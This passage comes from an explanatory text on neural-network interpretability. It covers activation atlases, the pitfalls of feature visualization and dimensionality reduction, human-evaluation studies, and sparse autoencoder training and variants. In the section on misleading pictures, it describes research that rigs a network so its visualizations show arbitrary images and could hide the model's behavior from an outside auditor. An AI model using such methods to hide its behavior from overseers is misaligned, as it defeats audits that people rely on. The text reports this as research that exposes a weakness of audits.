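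Without further constraints, the optimization tends to produce noisy patterns that activate the network strongly but mean nothing to people. Carter and colleagues applied small random transformations to the image during the optimization, so that the result would still activate the network when slightly changed. They also whitened the activation space, which improved the pictures for reasons they did not fully understand. *SALVE* (2025), which pictures the latents of a sparse autoencoder, penalizes large pixel values and sharp differences between neighboring pixels. Such constraints make the pictures easier to recognize, but some of what a person recognizes may come from the constraints and not from the network.

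### Averages that match no input

Suppose a sample contains A and B but not D, and that A and B share a cell. Their average is

((1, 0) + (−0.5, 0.866)) / 2 = (0.25, 0.433),

which is exactly half of D's vector. The cell's picture would therefore show features 1 and 2 together, although no input in the sample has both. If C joins the cell, the average becomes (0, 0), which has no direction, so there is nothing to picture.

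The same problem can occur in a real network. If activations are weighted sums of feature directions, averaging them also averages the feature values, so a cell in which half the patches contain fur and half contain grass could produce a picture of fur on grass. The effect should usually be milder than in the example, because the vectors in a real cell are usually more alike than A and B, which are 120 degrees apart. Looking at a few of the original patches in each cell would reveal the problem.

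A clustering algorithm such as k-means would reduce the problem, because it groups vectors by their distance in the full space rather than their position on a map. Carter and colleagues tried k-means and two other clustering methods, but found the resulting pictures harder to interpret. They also wanted a map that users could zoom into, which is easier with a grid. These are reasonable grounds for using a grid in a tool meant for exploration, but they don't show that its averages represent the activations better than cluster averages would.

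### Class attribution

The label on each cell comes from class attribution, an estimate of how much an activation vector contributes to a class's score. The score is the logit, the number that the network computes for each class before converting the scores to probabilities. For an activation vector h and a class c,

attribution = h · ∇ₕ logit_c.

The gradient ∇ₕ logit_c gives the rate at which the class score changes with each neuron's activation. The formula multiplies each rate by the neuron's activation and adds the results. The class scores are linear in the activations of mixed5b, the last layer before them, so the attributions there are exact. For earlier layers, the formula approximates the rest of the network as linear.

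This approximation can be poor. Suppose a class score in the running example equals ReLU(0.5·y₁ + 0.866·y₂ − 0.6), which is positive for D and zero for A, B and C. D's score is 0.4, but its attribution is 1, because the formula leaves out the 0.6 that the network subtracts. For A and B, the sum inside the ReLU is −0.1, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero.

A cell containing A and B would then have a picture that fits the class but no attribution to it. This can happen because an atlas computes the picture from the average activation vector and the label from the average of the separate attributions. In early layers the attributions are small and, according to Carter and colleagues, the top classes are fairly arbitrary, since a texture alone is weak evidence of an image's class.

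### What the maps of InceptionV1 show

The atlas of an early layer, mixed3b, shows mostly textures and simple patterns. The atlas of a middle layer, mixed4c, shows recognizable eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share. The pictures for the last layer, mixed5b, are closer to the output classes. Carter and colleagues illustrate this change with the regions that support the class "cabbage". The early layer's pictures are unspecific, the middle layer's show leaves that could belong to any plant, and the last layer's show leaves curved into balls.

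Some concepts separate from one layer to the next, and others merge. Layer mixed4a has a vague region for mammals, and the next layer has separate regions for people and animals. Sand and water have separate regions in mixed4c, both supporting the class "sandbar", but appear together in a single picture in mixed5b. The concepts get closer to the output classes in later layers, which agrees with Alain and Bengio's finding that linear probes predict the class better in those layers.

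Comparing "fireboat" with "streetcar" shows how a class can be built from shared parts. In mixed4d, an intermediate layer, the regions that support "fireboat" show windows, cranes and water. The region with windows supports "streetcar" even more strongly. The classes differ at this layer mainly in their backgrounds, with water supporting "fireboat" and buildings supporting "streetcar". Carter and colleagues acknowledge that they picked these examples by hand, so the comparison illustrates what an atlas can suggest but doesn't show how often such explanations are right.

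### The baseball and the shark

To study one class, Carter and colleagues made atlases from only the activations that support it. They used two filters. The first keeps an activation if it supports that class more than any other. The second keeps every activation with a large attribution to the class, even if it supports another class more, so it can include useful context, such as fish near a snorkeler.

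The researchers also compared pairs of classes. In these maps, the horizontal position is the difference between an activation's attributions to the two classes, and a layout algorithm sets only the vertical position. In the comparison of "grey whale" and "great white shark", one picture on the shark side looked like a baseball. The researchers suspected that the network used the same detector for the red stitching on a baseball and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

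In one test, pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale changed the network's top class to "great white shark", and a larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Other maps suggested that adding noodles would change the classification of a frying pan to a wok, and that adding a shiny metal object would change a snorkeler to a scuba diver. The metal object most strongly supported "steam locomotive", but the network apparently also used it to recognize air tanks.

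Carter and colleagues then tested ten such patches, each on 1,000 training images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class for about 2 in 5 images. When the researchers chose the most effective corner and patch size for each image, this rose to about 1 in 2. According to OpenAI, whose researchers worked on the project with others at Google, the noodle patch worked 45% of the time and some other patches up to 93%.

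These results are the strongest evidence that atlases can reveal something about a network's behavior, because they confirm predictions that people made from the maps. They don't show how reliable such predictions usually are. The researchers chose promising pairs of classes, tested only one network, and noted that not every comparison reveals such a patch. They compared each patch with random noise to check that it did more than cover part of the original object. Patches showing unrelated objects would have been a stricter control, since any natural object might affect the classification more than noise does.

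### What UMAP and t-SNE preserve

UMAP and t-SNE are algorithms that place high-dimensional vectors on a two-dimensional map. UMAP first connects each vector to its nearest neighbors in the full space, as *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) explains in an account of its steps. Each connection gets a weight p between 0 and 1, which is higher for closer neighbors. UMAP then computes similar weights q from the distances on the map and moves the points to minimize the cross-entropy between the two sets of weights. Up to a constant, this means minimizing

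Σ [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))],

summed over pairs of points. The first term pulls neighbors together and the second pushes other points apart. In t-SNE, the weights form a probability distribution over pairs, and the algorithm minimizes Σ p log(p/q). This makes it costly to separate neighbors but cheap to put unrelated points fairly close together.

Both methods therefore try to preserve neighborhoods, not distances. Once two unrelated clusters are far enough apart for q to be almost zero, moving them farther apart hardly changes the objective, so the gap between them on the map is a poor guide to their distance in the full space. Both methods also adjust their scale to how crowded the vectors are around each point, so dense and sparse regions can look alike. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), which uses UMAP to map token sequences, describes this as a common fault.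 It also affects the atlas, where a picture's size indicates how many vectors are in its cell.

Some distortion is unavoidable. In 512 dimensions, 513 points can all be the same distance apart, but in a plane only three can. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) describes theoretical work showing that any method with a fixed, small number of output dimensions misrepresents neighborhoods for almost all inputs. It also describes evidence that t-SNE can miss real clusters.

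*EmbedOR* (2025) mapped 25,000 images of handwritten digits and clothing and found that UMAP and t-SNE placed some pairs far apart that were close by the paper's own measure of distance. *Cluster and then Embed* (2025) warns that the sizes and relative positions of clusters need not reflect the original space. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that, despite such warnings, researchers commonly interpreted the distances between clusters on maps that do not preserve them.

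When two pictures are close together on an atlas, the network may treat the underlying patches alike, and the best way to check is to compare the activation vectors themselves. The distance between two far-apart regions can't be used to measure how different they are.

### Settings, paths and samples

A layout also depends on its settings, especially how many neighbors UMAP considers for each point. A small number emphasizes local detail, while a large number gives more weight to the overall arrangement. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) uses 300 neighbors to map activations from the language model Qwen3 during arithmetic, while *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) tries 3 to 12 for maps of emotion.

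The emotion study made this choice less arbitrary by picking, for every layer, the number of neighbors that gave the highest trustworthiness, a score that falls when points are neighbors on the map but not in the original space. Maps made with two other methods showed the same broad grouping into positive, neutral and negative emotions. Agreement between methods is better evidence for a pattern than a single map. Grid size also matters, because averaging over large cells can hide important differences.

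Carter and colleagues traced paths across their atlas along which the pictures changed gradually, for example from water to beach to rocky cliffs, or from one person to a crowd. They drew these paths on the finished map and cautioned that nobody knows how the paths run through the full activation space. In the running example, the straight path from C to D passes through (0, 0), where no feature can be read. But a map could place C and D on either side of A, which would suggest a smooth transition through feature 1 that does not exist in the activation space.

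Researchers also cannot line up the maps of two layers or two models, because UMAP computes each layout separately and may put similar pictures in completely different places. Carter and colleagues considered atlases inadequate for improving models, partly because they could learn little from comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

An atlas also shows only activations from the sample. Carter and colleagues generally used a million, although 100,000 were often enough. In a sample of a million, a pattern that occurs in one patch out of 10,000 would contribute about 100 vectors, which may be averaged out in a larger cell. One that occurs in one patch out of 10 million would probably be missing. The atlas also reflects the sample's biases. Carter and colleagues noticed that the people in their pictures had a uniform skin color and suspected that this reflected the training images.

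Finally, an atlas doesn't show how activations combine. A map with cells for A, B and D wouldn't show that D is the sum of A and B. Carter and colleagues considered this loss of compositional structure a basic limitation of the method.

### Whether the pictures help people

Several experiments have tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a part of a network responds to. They are indirect evidence about atlases, because they used pictures of single units, mostly channels (sets of neurons that apply the same computation at every position), while atlases use pictures of averaged activation vectors.

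In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants two photographs, one that activated a channel of InceptionV1 strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked them to pick the one that activated it strongly. As a guide, participants saw either generated pictures or other photographs that activated the same channel very strongly or very weakly. Ten people took part in the main experiment and 23 in a second one, which varied the number of guide images.

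Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether generated pictures isolate the cause of a channel's activation better than photographs, where features such as a dog's eyes and face appear together. Crowd workers saw two copies of a photograph, each with a different square covered, and had to choose the one that still activated the channel more strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in both experiments.

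| Task | Generated pictures | Photographs | No guide images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, nine strong and nine weak guide images | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
| Choose between two photographs, one strong guide image | 64% | 73% | not tested |
| Choose between two covered copies | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

Generated pictures helped in the first task, but photographs helped more. The gap was larger in the second experiment by Borowski and colleagues, where participants given the full set of guide images scored 72% with generated pictures and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than other participants. An atlas shows one picture per cell, so the closest condition is the one with a single guide image. In that condition, participants shown generated pictures did only moderately better than guessing.

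In the task with covered copies, generated pictures had no clear advantage over photographs. Both raised accuracy by only about seven percentage points compared with having no guide images. Choosing the copy in which the main object was less covered gave 63% accuracy, so much of the participants' success may have come from general knowledge about photographs.

These tasks used photographs that produced extreme activations. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses about units in nine image models. Photographs helped more than generated pictures for every model, and newer or larger models were no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the models, the researchers made the task slightly harder by replacing the most extreme photographs with ones near the top and bottom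 1% of activations. Accuracy then fell almost to chance with generated pictures and fell sharply with photographs. A picture of what activates a unit most is therefore a poor guide to its more ordinary activations.

### Pictures that mislead

More basically, a picture can be unrelated to what a unit does on real images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by adding a small classifier to InceptionV1 that was 99.5% accurate at distinguishing photographs from images produced during feature visualization. Each modified unit responded to photographs as before but switched to a different response for generated images, so the researchers could make its visualization show anything they chose, including the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

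In a second demonstration, Geirhos and colleagues made all 512 units of one layer in another network produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy. Someone could use such methods to hide a model's behavior from an outside auditor. Ordinary networks have not been deliberately altered to deceive in this way, so the researchers also tested an unmodified InceptionV1.

They compared the activations produced by pictures generated for its output classes with those produced by photographs of the same classes. A score of 1 means that a picture's activations are as similar to those of photographs of its class as those photographs' activations are to one another, and 0 means that they are only as similar as the activations of photographs from different classes. The pictures scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last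 third. The network therefore gave the right output for a picture generated for "cat", but processed it differently from photographs of cats in most layers.

Geirhos and colleagues also proved a limit on what such pictures can guarantee. Many different functions have the same highest and lowest activations on the same images. So for general neural networks, no rule based only on a unit's extremes and the images that produce them can guarantee better predictions of its activations on other images than always guessing the midpoint between the extremes. This worst-case result doesn't contradict the experiments in which generated pictures helped people with real networks, but it means the usefulness of the pictures needs testing in each case.

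An atlas picture is more constrained than one that only maximizes a single unit, because it has to match a whole activation vector. But it only has to match at one layer, so it could still do so through unusual activations in earlier layers. One could check this with the comparison that Geirhos and colleagues used, replacing their photographs from a class with the original patches in a cell. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining it with real examples. The baseball patch is a good example of this practice, because the researchers used photographs to test the hypothesis they had formed from the picture.

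### Better pictures

Newer methods produce more recognizable pictures. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called MACO, which treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, fixes the strength of each pattern at its average in natural images, and optimizes only how the patterns line up. In an experiment with 174 participants and a similar task with covered photographs, MACO's pictures led to better predictions than the older method's, which did not help significantly more than no pictures at all.

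*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of real images that strongly activate the unit, instead of maximizing an activation. CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, recognized the intended class in 67% of the pictures VITAL made for one network, compared with 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants also described VITAL's pictures more accurately than other generated pictures. But neither test shows whether VITAL's pictures are more informative than the real images used to make them, and pictures from earlier methods were less informative than real images.

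Image generators can produce even more natural pictures. *DEXTER* (2025) uses a text-guided generator and scores 0.94 on a measure of image quality, against 0.37 to 0.89 for four earlier methods. But it is difficult to separate what the generator adds from what comes from the network under study. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also argues that a text prompt loses information about what a unit responds to, and proposes a method that avoids text prompts.

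A visualization can also show a change instead of an extreme. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) combines a real image with two reconstructions of it, one with a feature's activation reduced and one with it increased. Consistent differences between the two reconstructions indicate what the feature represents.

### Maps of language models and latents

Researchers still make atlases in the original style. *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability* (2026) applies the method to a model that classifies images of tissue. The paper warns that the pictures depend on the model, the settings and the dataset, and that they do not faithfully reconstruct how the model reaches its decisions.

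Generating examples is harder for language models than for image networks because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed in small steps. Researchers therefore usually show real passages in which a feature is most active. This may not matter much, since photographs were more helpful than generated pictures in the experiments on image networks. Some work on images also uses real examples. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the patches that activate a latent most, because in early layers a latent may be active in only one patch of an image.

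Many recent maps also differ from an atlas in that each point is a latent of a sparse autoencoder, not an activation vector. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) includes a map of 32,000 latents from the image model DINOv2. Nearby points on such a map represent similar latents rather than inputs that the network treats alike. The map can also include links between latents that are often active together, which adds some of the information about combinations that the original atlas lacked.

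A map of latents can stay fixed while the input changes. *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) places latents on a map by their dictionary directions, then shows which ones are active when a language model reads the same article with a question about either the stock market or employment. The fixed positions let readers compare which regions are active under each question, but a point's brightness is not an absolute activation level that can be compared between displays. The paper cautions that neither the shape of the map nor the separation between groups is independent evidence that the groups are meaningful.

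Comparing different models requires a shared set of latents. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains one dictionary on several image models at once, so the same latent can be examined in each. This method matches parts of different models through the shared dictionary, not through the layout. Some latents were active only for DINOv2, including several that respond to perspective and depth.

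Other tools let users test ideas they get from a map. *ConceptViz* (2025) groups the latents of a language model and lets users enter text to see whether a latent responds as expected. In one example, a latent that seemed related to superheroes responded to entertainment franchises such as Harry Potter but not to a traditional hero such as Hercules. Only 12 computer science students, all with experience in language model research, took part in the tool's evaluation, so it is weak evidence of how useful such maps are to other people.

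*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) divides the latents of Gemma and Llama models into groups based on their activations on a set of sentences. For the main map, the researchers tried between 10 and 300 groups and chose the number partly by having a language model rate how well descriptions of the groups fitted. They state that these ratings do not independently validate the map. They also excluded latents that were active on less than 3% of the samples for Gemma, or 1% for Llama. This removes inactive latents but could also remove latents for rare concepts, which are the hardest to find by other methods without a list of concepts to test.

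## Sparse autoencoders: decomposing activations without labels

A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation vector by adding up a few directions from its dictionary. This makes it a tool for finding when one activation vector is the sum of two others, which an activation atlas doesn't show.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns an activation vector y into a code z, with one number per latent. The decoder turns the code into an approximation ŷ of the original vector:

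z = σ(Wy + b)

ŷ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ + c

Here n is the number of latents, vᵢ is the dictionary direction of latent i, W contains one row of weights per latent, and b and c are offsets. The numbers in Wy + b are the pre-activations. The function σ sets most of them to zero, and in the basic version it is ReLU. Training minimizes the average over a large sample of

‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ).

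The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which pushes latent activations toward zero. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions.

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more latents than its input has dimensions, unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which compresses its input by having fewer. Only a few of the sparse autoencoder's latents are active on any one input. For a model with 4,096 dimensions per layer, *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, of which at most 50 or 100 are active at a time.

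The most direct measure of sparsity is L0, the number of active latents. But L0 changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't minimize it directly. The L1 penalty avoids this problem but creates others. One is that halving every latent's activation and doubling the length of every dictionary direction halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Researchers usually prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at 1.

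The other problem is shrinkage. Suppose only one latent is active for input A in the running example, with direction a1 and strength z. The loss is (1 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, the strength that minimizes the loss is 0.9, although the true feature value is 1.

### The running example in one step

If the encoder's weights and the dictionary directions are both the true feature directions a1, a2 and a3, and there are no offsets, the pre-activations are the inner products of y with those directions.

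| Input | Pre-activations | Code after ReLU | True feature values |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| B | (−0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| C | (−0.5, −0.5, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |
| D | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

D activates the right latents, but at half strength. The inner product of a1 and a2 is −0.5, so each feature reduces the other's reading. The reconstruction is (0.25, 0.433), half of D's vector.

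Training could correct this error, because the encoder's weights don't have to equal the dictionary directions. If latent 1 reads y₁ + 0.577·y₂ and latent 2 reads 1.155·y₂, D gets the code (1, 1, 0) and the other three codes stay correct. But an input with features 1 and 3 then gets the code (0, 0, 0.5), so the encoder misses feature 1. Training can make a one-step encoder more accurate on combinations that are common in its training data but less accurate on others.

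### A training run

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe in *Gemma Scope 2* how they trained a large public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 language models. The main steps for a single layer are as follows.

1. The researchers run the language model on text similar to its own training text and collect the layer's activation vectors.
2. They divide all the vectors by one fixed number, so that the average squared length is 1. The same settings then work for different layers.
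3. They start with random dictionary directions of length 1 and copy them into the encoder as its initial weights.
4. The autoencoder rebuilds a batch of 4,096 vectors, and an optimizer adjusts its weights to reduce the loss.
5. The researchers rescale the dictionary directions to length 1 and continue with the next batch. They raise the sparsity penalty gradually from zero over the first 50,000 batches.

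A small run can use a billion tokens, which at this batch size means about 244,000 updates.

Some latents die during training, meaning that they stop activating and no longer contribute anything. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures. Copying the dictionary into the encoder at the start helped, as did adding a loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones have missed. With both changes, only 7% of latents were dead in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million.

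Researchers then measure the reconstruction error and the average number of active latents. They also replace the model's activation vectors with the reconstructions and check how much worse its predictions become. For their largest autoencoder, trained on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% on a common scale, where 0% corresponds to replacing the vectors with zeros. Even poor reconstructions score well on this scale, because replacing the vectors with zeros makes the predictions so much worse. On a stricter comparison, GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of the computing power used to train GPT-4.

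A low reconstruction error isn't enough either. An autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible vector. It would reconstruct each input perfectly with a single active latent, but reveal nothing about the structure of the activations.

### Five variants

The main variants differ in how they choose the active latents, except for Matryoshka, which changes the reconstruction loss.

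| Variant | Latents that stay active | Source of sparsity | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | those with a positive pre-activation | L1 penalty | varies |
| JumpReLU | those above a threshold learned for each latent | L0 penalty | varies |
| TopK | the k largest | the selection rule | at most k |
| BatchTopK | the k × N largest in a batch of N inputs | the selection rule | varies, with an average of k |
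| Matryoshka | as in the variant it builds on | as in the variant it builds on | as in the variant it builds on |

*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a weakness of ReLU that JumpReLU addresses. A latent's pre-activation is often slightly positive even when its feature is absent. Lowering the offset b removes these false activations but also shrinks the correct ones. JumpReLU sets every pre-activation below a threshold to zero and leaves those above it unchanged.

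A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the output for a given input, so the ordinary gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate how the average loss would change, using pre-activations close to the threshold. Training raises the threshold if those borderline activations improve the reconstruction by less than the penalty λ, and lowers it if the improvement is greater than λ.

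TopK needs no penalty and therefore causes no shrinkage, but it allows the same number of latents for a simple input as for a complicated one. BatchTopK instead sets a total for the whole batch, which inputs can share unequally. In the running example, TopK with k = 1 keeps only one of D's two latents. BatchTopK with a total of five active latents for the four inputs keeps one each for A, B and C, and two for D. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, found that their autoencoder used a single latent for some tokens and more than 80 for others. After training, they replaced the batch rule with one fixed threshold so that an input's code would not depend on the other inputs in the batch.

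On a larger Gemma 2 model, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at the same sparsity. BatchTopK did better than both on GPT-2 Small. On a smaller Gemma 2 model, BatchTopK had the lowest reconstruction error, but JumpReLU usually degraded the model's predictions less. These differences may matter little in practice. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found randomly chosen latents from JumpReLU and TopK about equally interpretable. Barez and colleagues caution that better reconstruction at a given sparsity does not reliably improve results on other tasks.

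Matryoshka autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, address a problem with all these sparsity rules, which can make a code sparser without making it more faithful to the features. In the running example, a fourth latent with D's direction could represent D with one active latent instead of the two in the code (1, 1, 0). This would halve the L1 penalty, even though the new latent only combines two existing features.

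Something similar can happen to general concepts. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, found a latent for female words in a small dictionary. In a larger dictionary, the corresponding latent no longer responded to the name "Lily", which had a latent of its own. This is called feature absorption. Their remedy is to require good reconstructions from several nested parts of the dictionary:

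loss = Σₘ ‖y − ŷₘ‖²,

where ŷₘ uses only the first m latents and the sum covers several values of m. They also add the usual term for dead latents. The first latents have to reconstruct the input without help from the later ones, which encourages them to represent general features. In an artificial dataset where specific features occurred only together with a more general one, a standard autoencoder's general latent switched off whenever a specific one was active. The Matryoshka version kept both active, at the cost of slightly worse reconstruction in tests on a language model. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this training still doesn't ensure that the same useful latents appear in every run.

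### How latents get names

Training produces numbered latents without names. To label one, researchers usually collect passages on which it is strongly active and others on which it is weak or inactive, then ask a language model what distinguishes the two sets. For congressional speeches, Peng and colleagues list labels such as "Postal Service or postal reform" and "A person named Katie or Kathryn".

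To score a label, a language model can mark which passages in a separate sample fit it, without seeing the latent's activations. The score measures how well these marks agree with the activations. Two common measures are precision, the share of marked passages that activate the latent, and recall, the share of activating passages that are marked. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

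A score that depends mostly on recall favors labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" covers all of these cases and so has perfect recall, but it also covers many uses of "stop" on which the latent is inactive. This problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, where latents tend to be more specific. A sample that contains few of these inactive cases can hide the problem.

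In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) used 36 autoencoders for a Gemma 2 model to examine latents that seemed to represent the first letter of a token. For each letter, they chose the most specific latent that was active on 70% of the tokens beginning with it. The latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. One latent for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seemed to represent a "b" near the start of a token. The choice of test data made a large difference. A rule describing this latent scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55.

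Another way to label a latent is by its effect on the model's output. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a latent's dictionary direction with the vectors the model uses to score possible next words. The latent most directly promotes the words with the highest inner products. According to the survey, these labels are more promising than labels based on the input for controlling what a model writes. The two kinds of label may differ, since the text that activates a latent need not resemble the text it promotes.

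### From vision science to public dictionaries

The idea of a sparse code comes from neuroscience, where researchers proposed in the 1960s that brains represent information with a few active signals at a time. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned a dictionary from photographs of natural scenes and found that its elements resembled the patterns that cells in the primary visual cortex respond to. Classical dictionary-learning methods search for the best code for each input separately. A sparse autoencoder's encoder computes the code in one step, which makes the method practical for the billions of activation vectors from a language model.

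By the early 2010s, researchers had trained sparse autoencoders directly on images, where the latents often detected edges. In 2023, two groups, led by Cunningham and Bricken, applied the method to activations from small language models. They found latents for concepts such as Arabic text and citations in scientific papers. In 2024, Anthropic trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, although only 12 million remained active. Within weeks, Gao and colleagues published their work on GPT-4. They found that reconstruction error fell predictably as they added latents, but that larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error.

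Training at this scale is expensive, so many researchers use published dictionaries. The main collections available in 2026 include the following.

| Collection | Language models | Variant | Latents per dictionary | Typical number active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes up to 27 billion parameters | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
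| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | TopK | 32,000 or 128,000 | about 30 to 35 |
| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | TopK | 32,000 to 128,000 | 50 or 100 |

The original Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, is still available. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), which announces its successor, reports that the project stored about 110 petabytes of data. Anyone can explore Gemma Scope 2's latents on Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) page without running the model.

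Sparse autoencoders can fail to reconstruct a large part of a model's activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested six autoencoders from the Llama Scope collection and found that they left 32% to 42% of the variance unexplained. At each of the three layers tested, the autoencoder with four times as many latents reduced the unexplained variance by only 5 to 7 percentage points.

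### What the method assumes

A sparse autoencoder can describe a layer faithfully only if three assumptions hold at least approximately. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, which is needed because the decoder only adds up directions. Earlier research suggests that some language models represent the days of the week around a circle. No single direction can represent such a feature, so an autoencoder has to spread it over several latents.

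Second, only a few features can be active at once. If an input has 80 active features and the autoencoder allows only 50 active latents, the autoencoder has to omit or combine some features. According to *Priors in Time* (2025), the BatchTopK sparsity rule also in effect treats the codes of different inputs as independent, although the features of neighboring words in a text are often related.

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that the third assumption, about how concepts are arranged in activation space, depends on the type of encoder. The paper describes an encoder's last step as a projection, which replaces the pre-activations with the nearest vector in a set of permitted vectors, called the constraint set. For ReLU, this set contains every vector without negative entries, so D's pre-activations, (0.5, 0.5, −1), become (0.5, 0.5, 0). TopK also requires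 that at most k entries be nonzero. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a second projection that sets each entry to 0 or 1 to determine which latents are active.

The constraint set limits the shape of the region in which a latent can be active. With ReLU or JumpReLU, this region is always one side of a flat boundary, so a single latent can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. In the running example, an input with no active features has the vector (0, 0), which lies inside the triangle formed by A, B and C. Any flat boundary leaves at least one corner of the triangle on the same side as (0, 0), so no single ReLU latent can respond to this input without also responding to a corner.

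TopK keeps only the k largest latent activations, so the region where each latent is active depends mainly on direction. In the example with k = 1, each latent is active in a 120-degree wedge. TopK allows more varied shapes, but the fixed k implies that every concept needs about the same number of latents.

### Tests with concepts that break the assumptions

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions with clusters of artificial data, each representing a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters far from the origin, where a straight line could separate them from the others, and some closer in, where it could not. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for an outer cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for an inner one. TopK latents had intermediate scores for both. The ReLU and JumpReLU codes for three separate clusters were so similar that a clustering algorithm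 merged them.

A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each varying in a different number of dimensions, from 6 to 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than that cluster's number of dimensions, so a k that suited the simplest cluster was far too low for the most complex one. ReLU and JumpReLU adapted the number of active latents to each cluster and reached 80% for nearly all of them.

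The researchers also designed SpaDE, an encoder without these two restrictions. It gives each latent a reference point in activation space and computes the code from the distances to these points instead of from inner products. The code's entries must be nonnegative and add up to 1, so the number of active latents can vary. SpaDE had latents with an F1 of 1 for both the inner and the outer cluster. It also scored highest on two trained networks. The concepts were parts of speech in a small transformer that had learned an artificial grammar, and ten classes of photographs in the image model DINOv2.

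These experiments show that the choice of encoder can determine which concepts an autoencoder finds. They don't show how often this matters in large language models. The artificial clusters were designed to break the assumptions, and the autoencoders for DINOv2 had only 200 latents. In all the tests, each input belonged to one concept, whereas sparse autoencoders are meant for inputs that combine several. SpaDE itself assumes that concepts are separated by distance, and it sometimes divided one cluster among several latents. Hindupur and colleagues present it as an example of designing an encoder for a known arrangement of concepts, not as the best choice in general.

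Several latents together may identify a concept that no single latent matches. In the example, suppose three ReLU latents have the pre-activations 0.4 − a1·y, 0.4 − a2·y and 0.4 − a3·y. All three are active for (0, 0), while each of A, B, C and D turns off at least one. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in trained autoencoders. For an artificial concept surrounded by others, the best single ReLU latent had an F1 of 0.41, but requiring seven latents to be active at once raised it to 0.89. With TopK, three latents raised it from 0.44 to 0.96. Someone labeling the latents one at a time would probably have missed this concept, although the codes contained enough information to identify it.

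## When features outnumber dimensions: limits of linear read-out

A linear probe relies on linear accessibility, which is a stronger property than linear representation. Garg and colleagues define it in terms of an error. Feature i is linearly accessible to within ε if some probe vector bᵢ satisfies

|bᵢ·y − zᵢ| < ε

for every input in a given set. If a layer has at least as many dimensions as features, and no feature direction is a combination of the others, linear storage guarantees linear access. With more features than dimensions, it doesn't.

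### A label that no line separates

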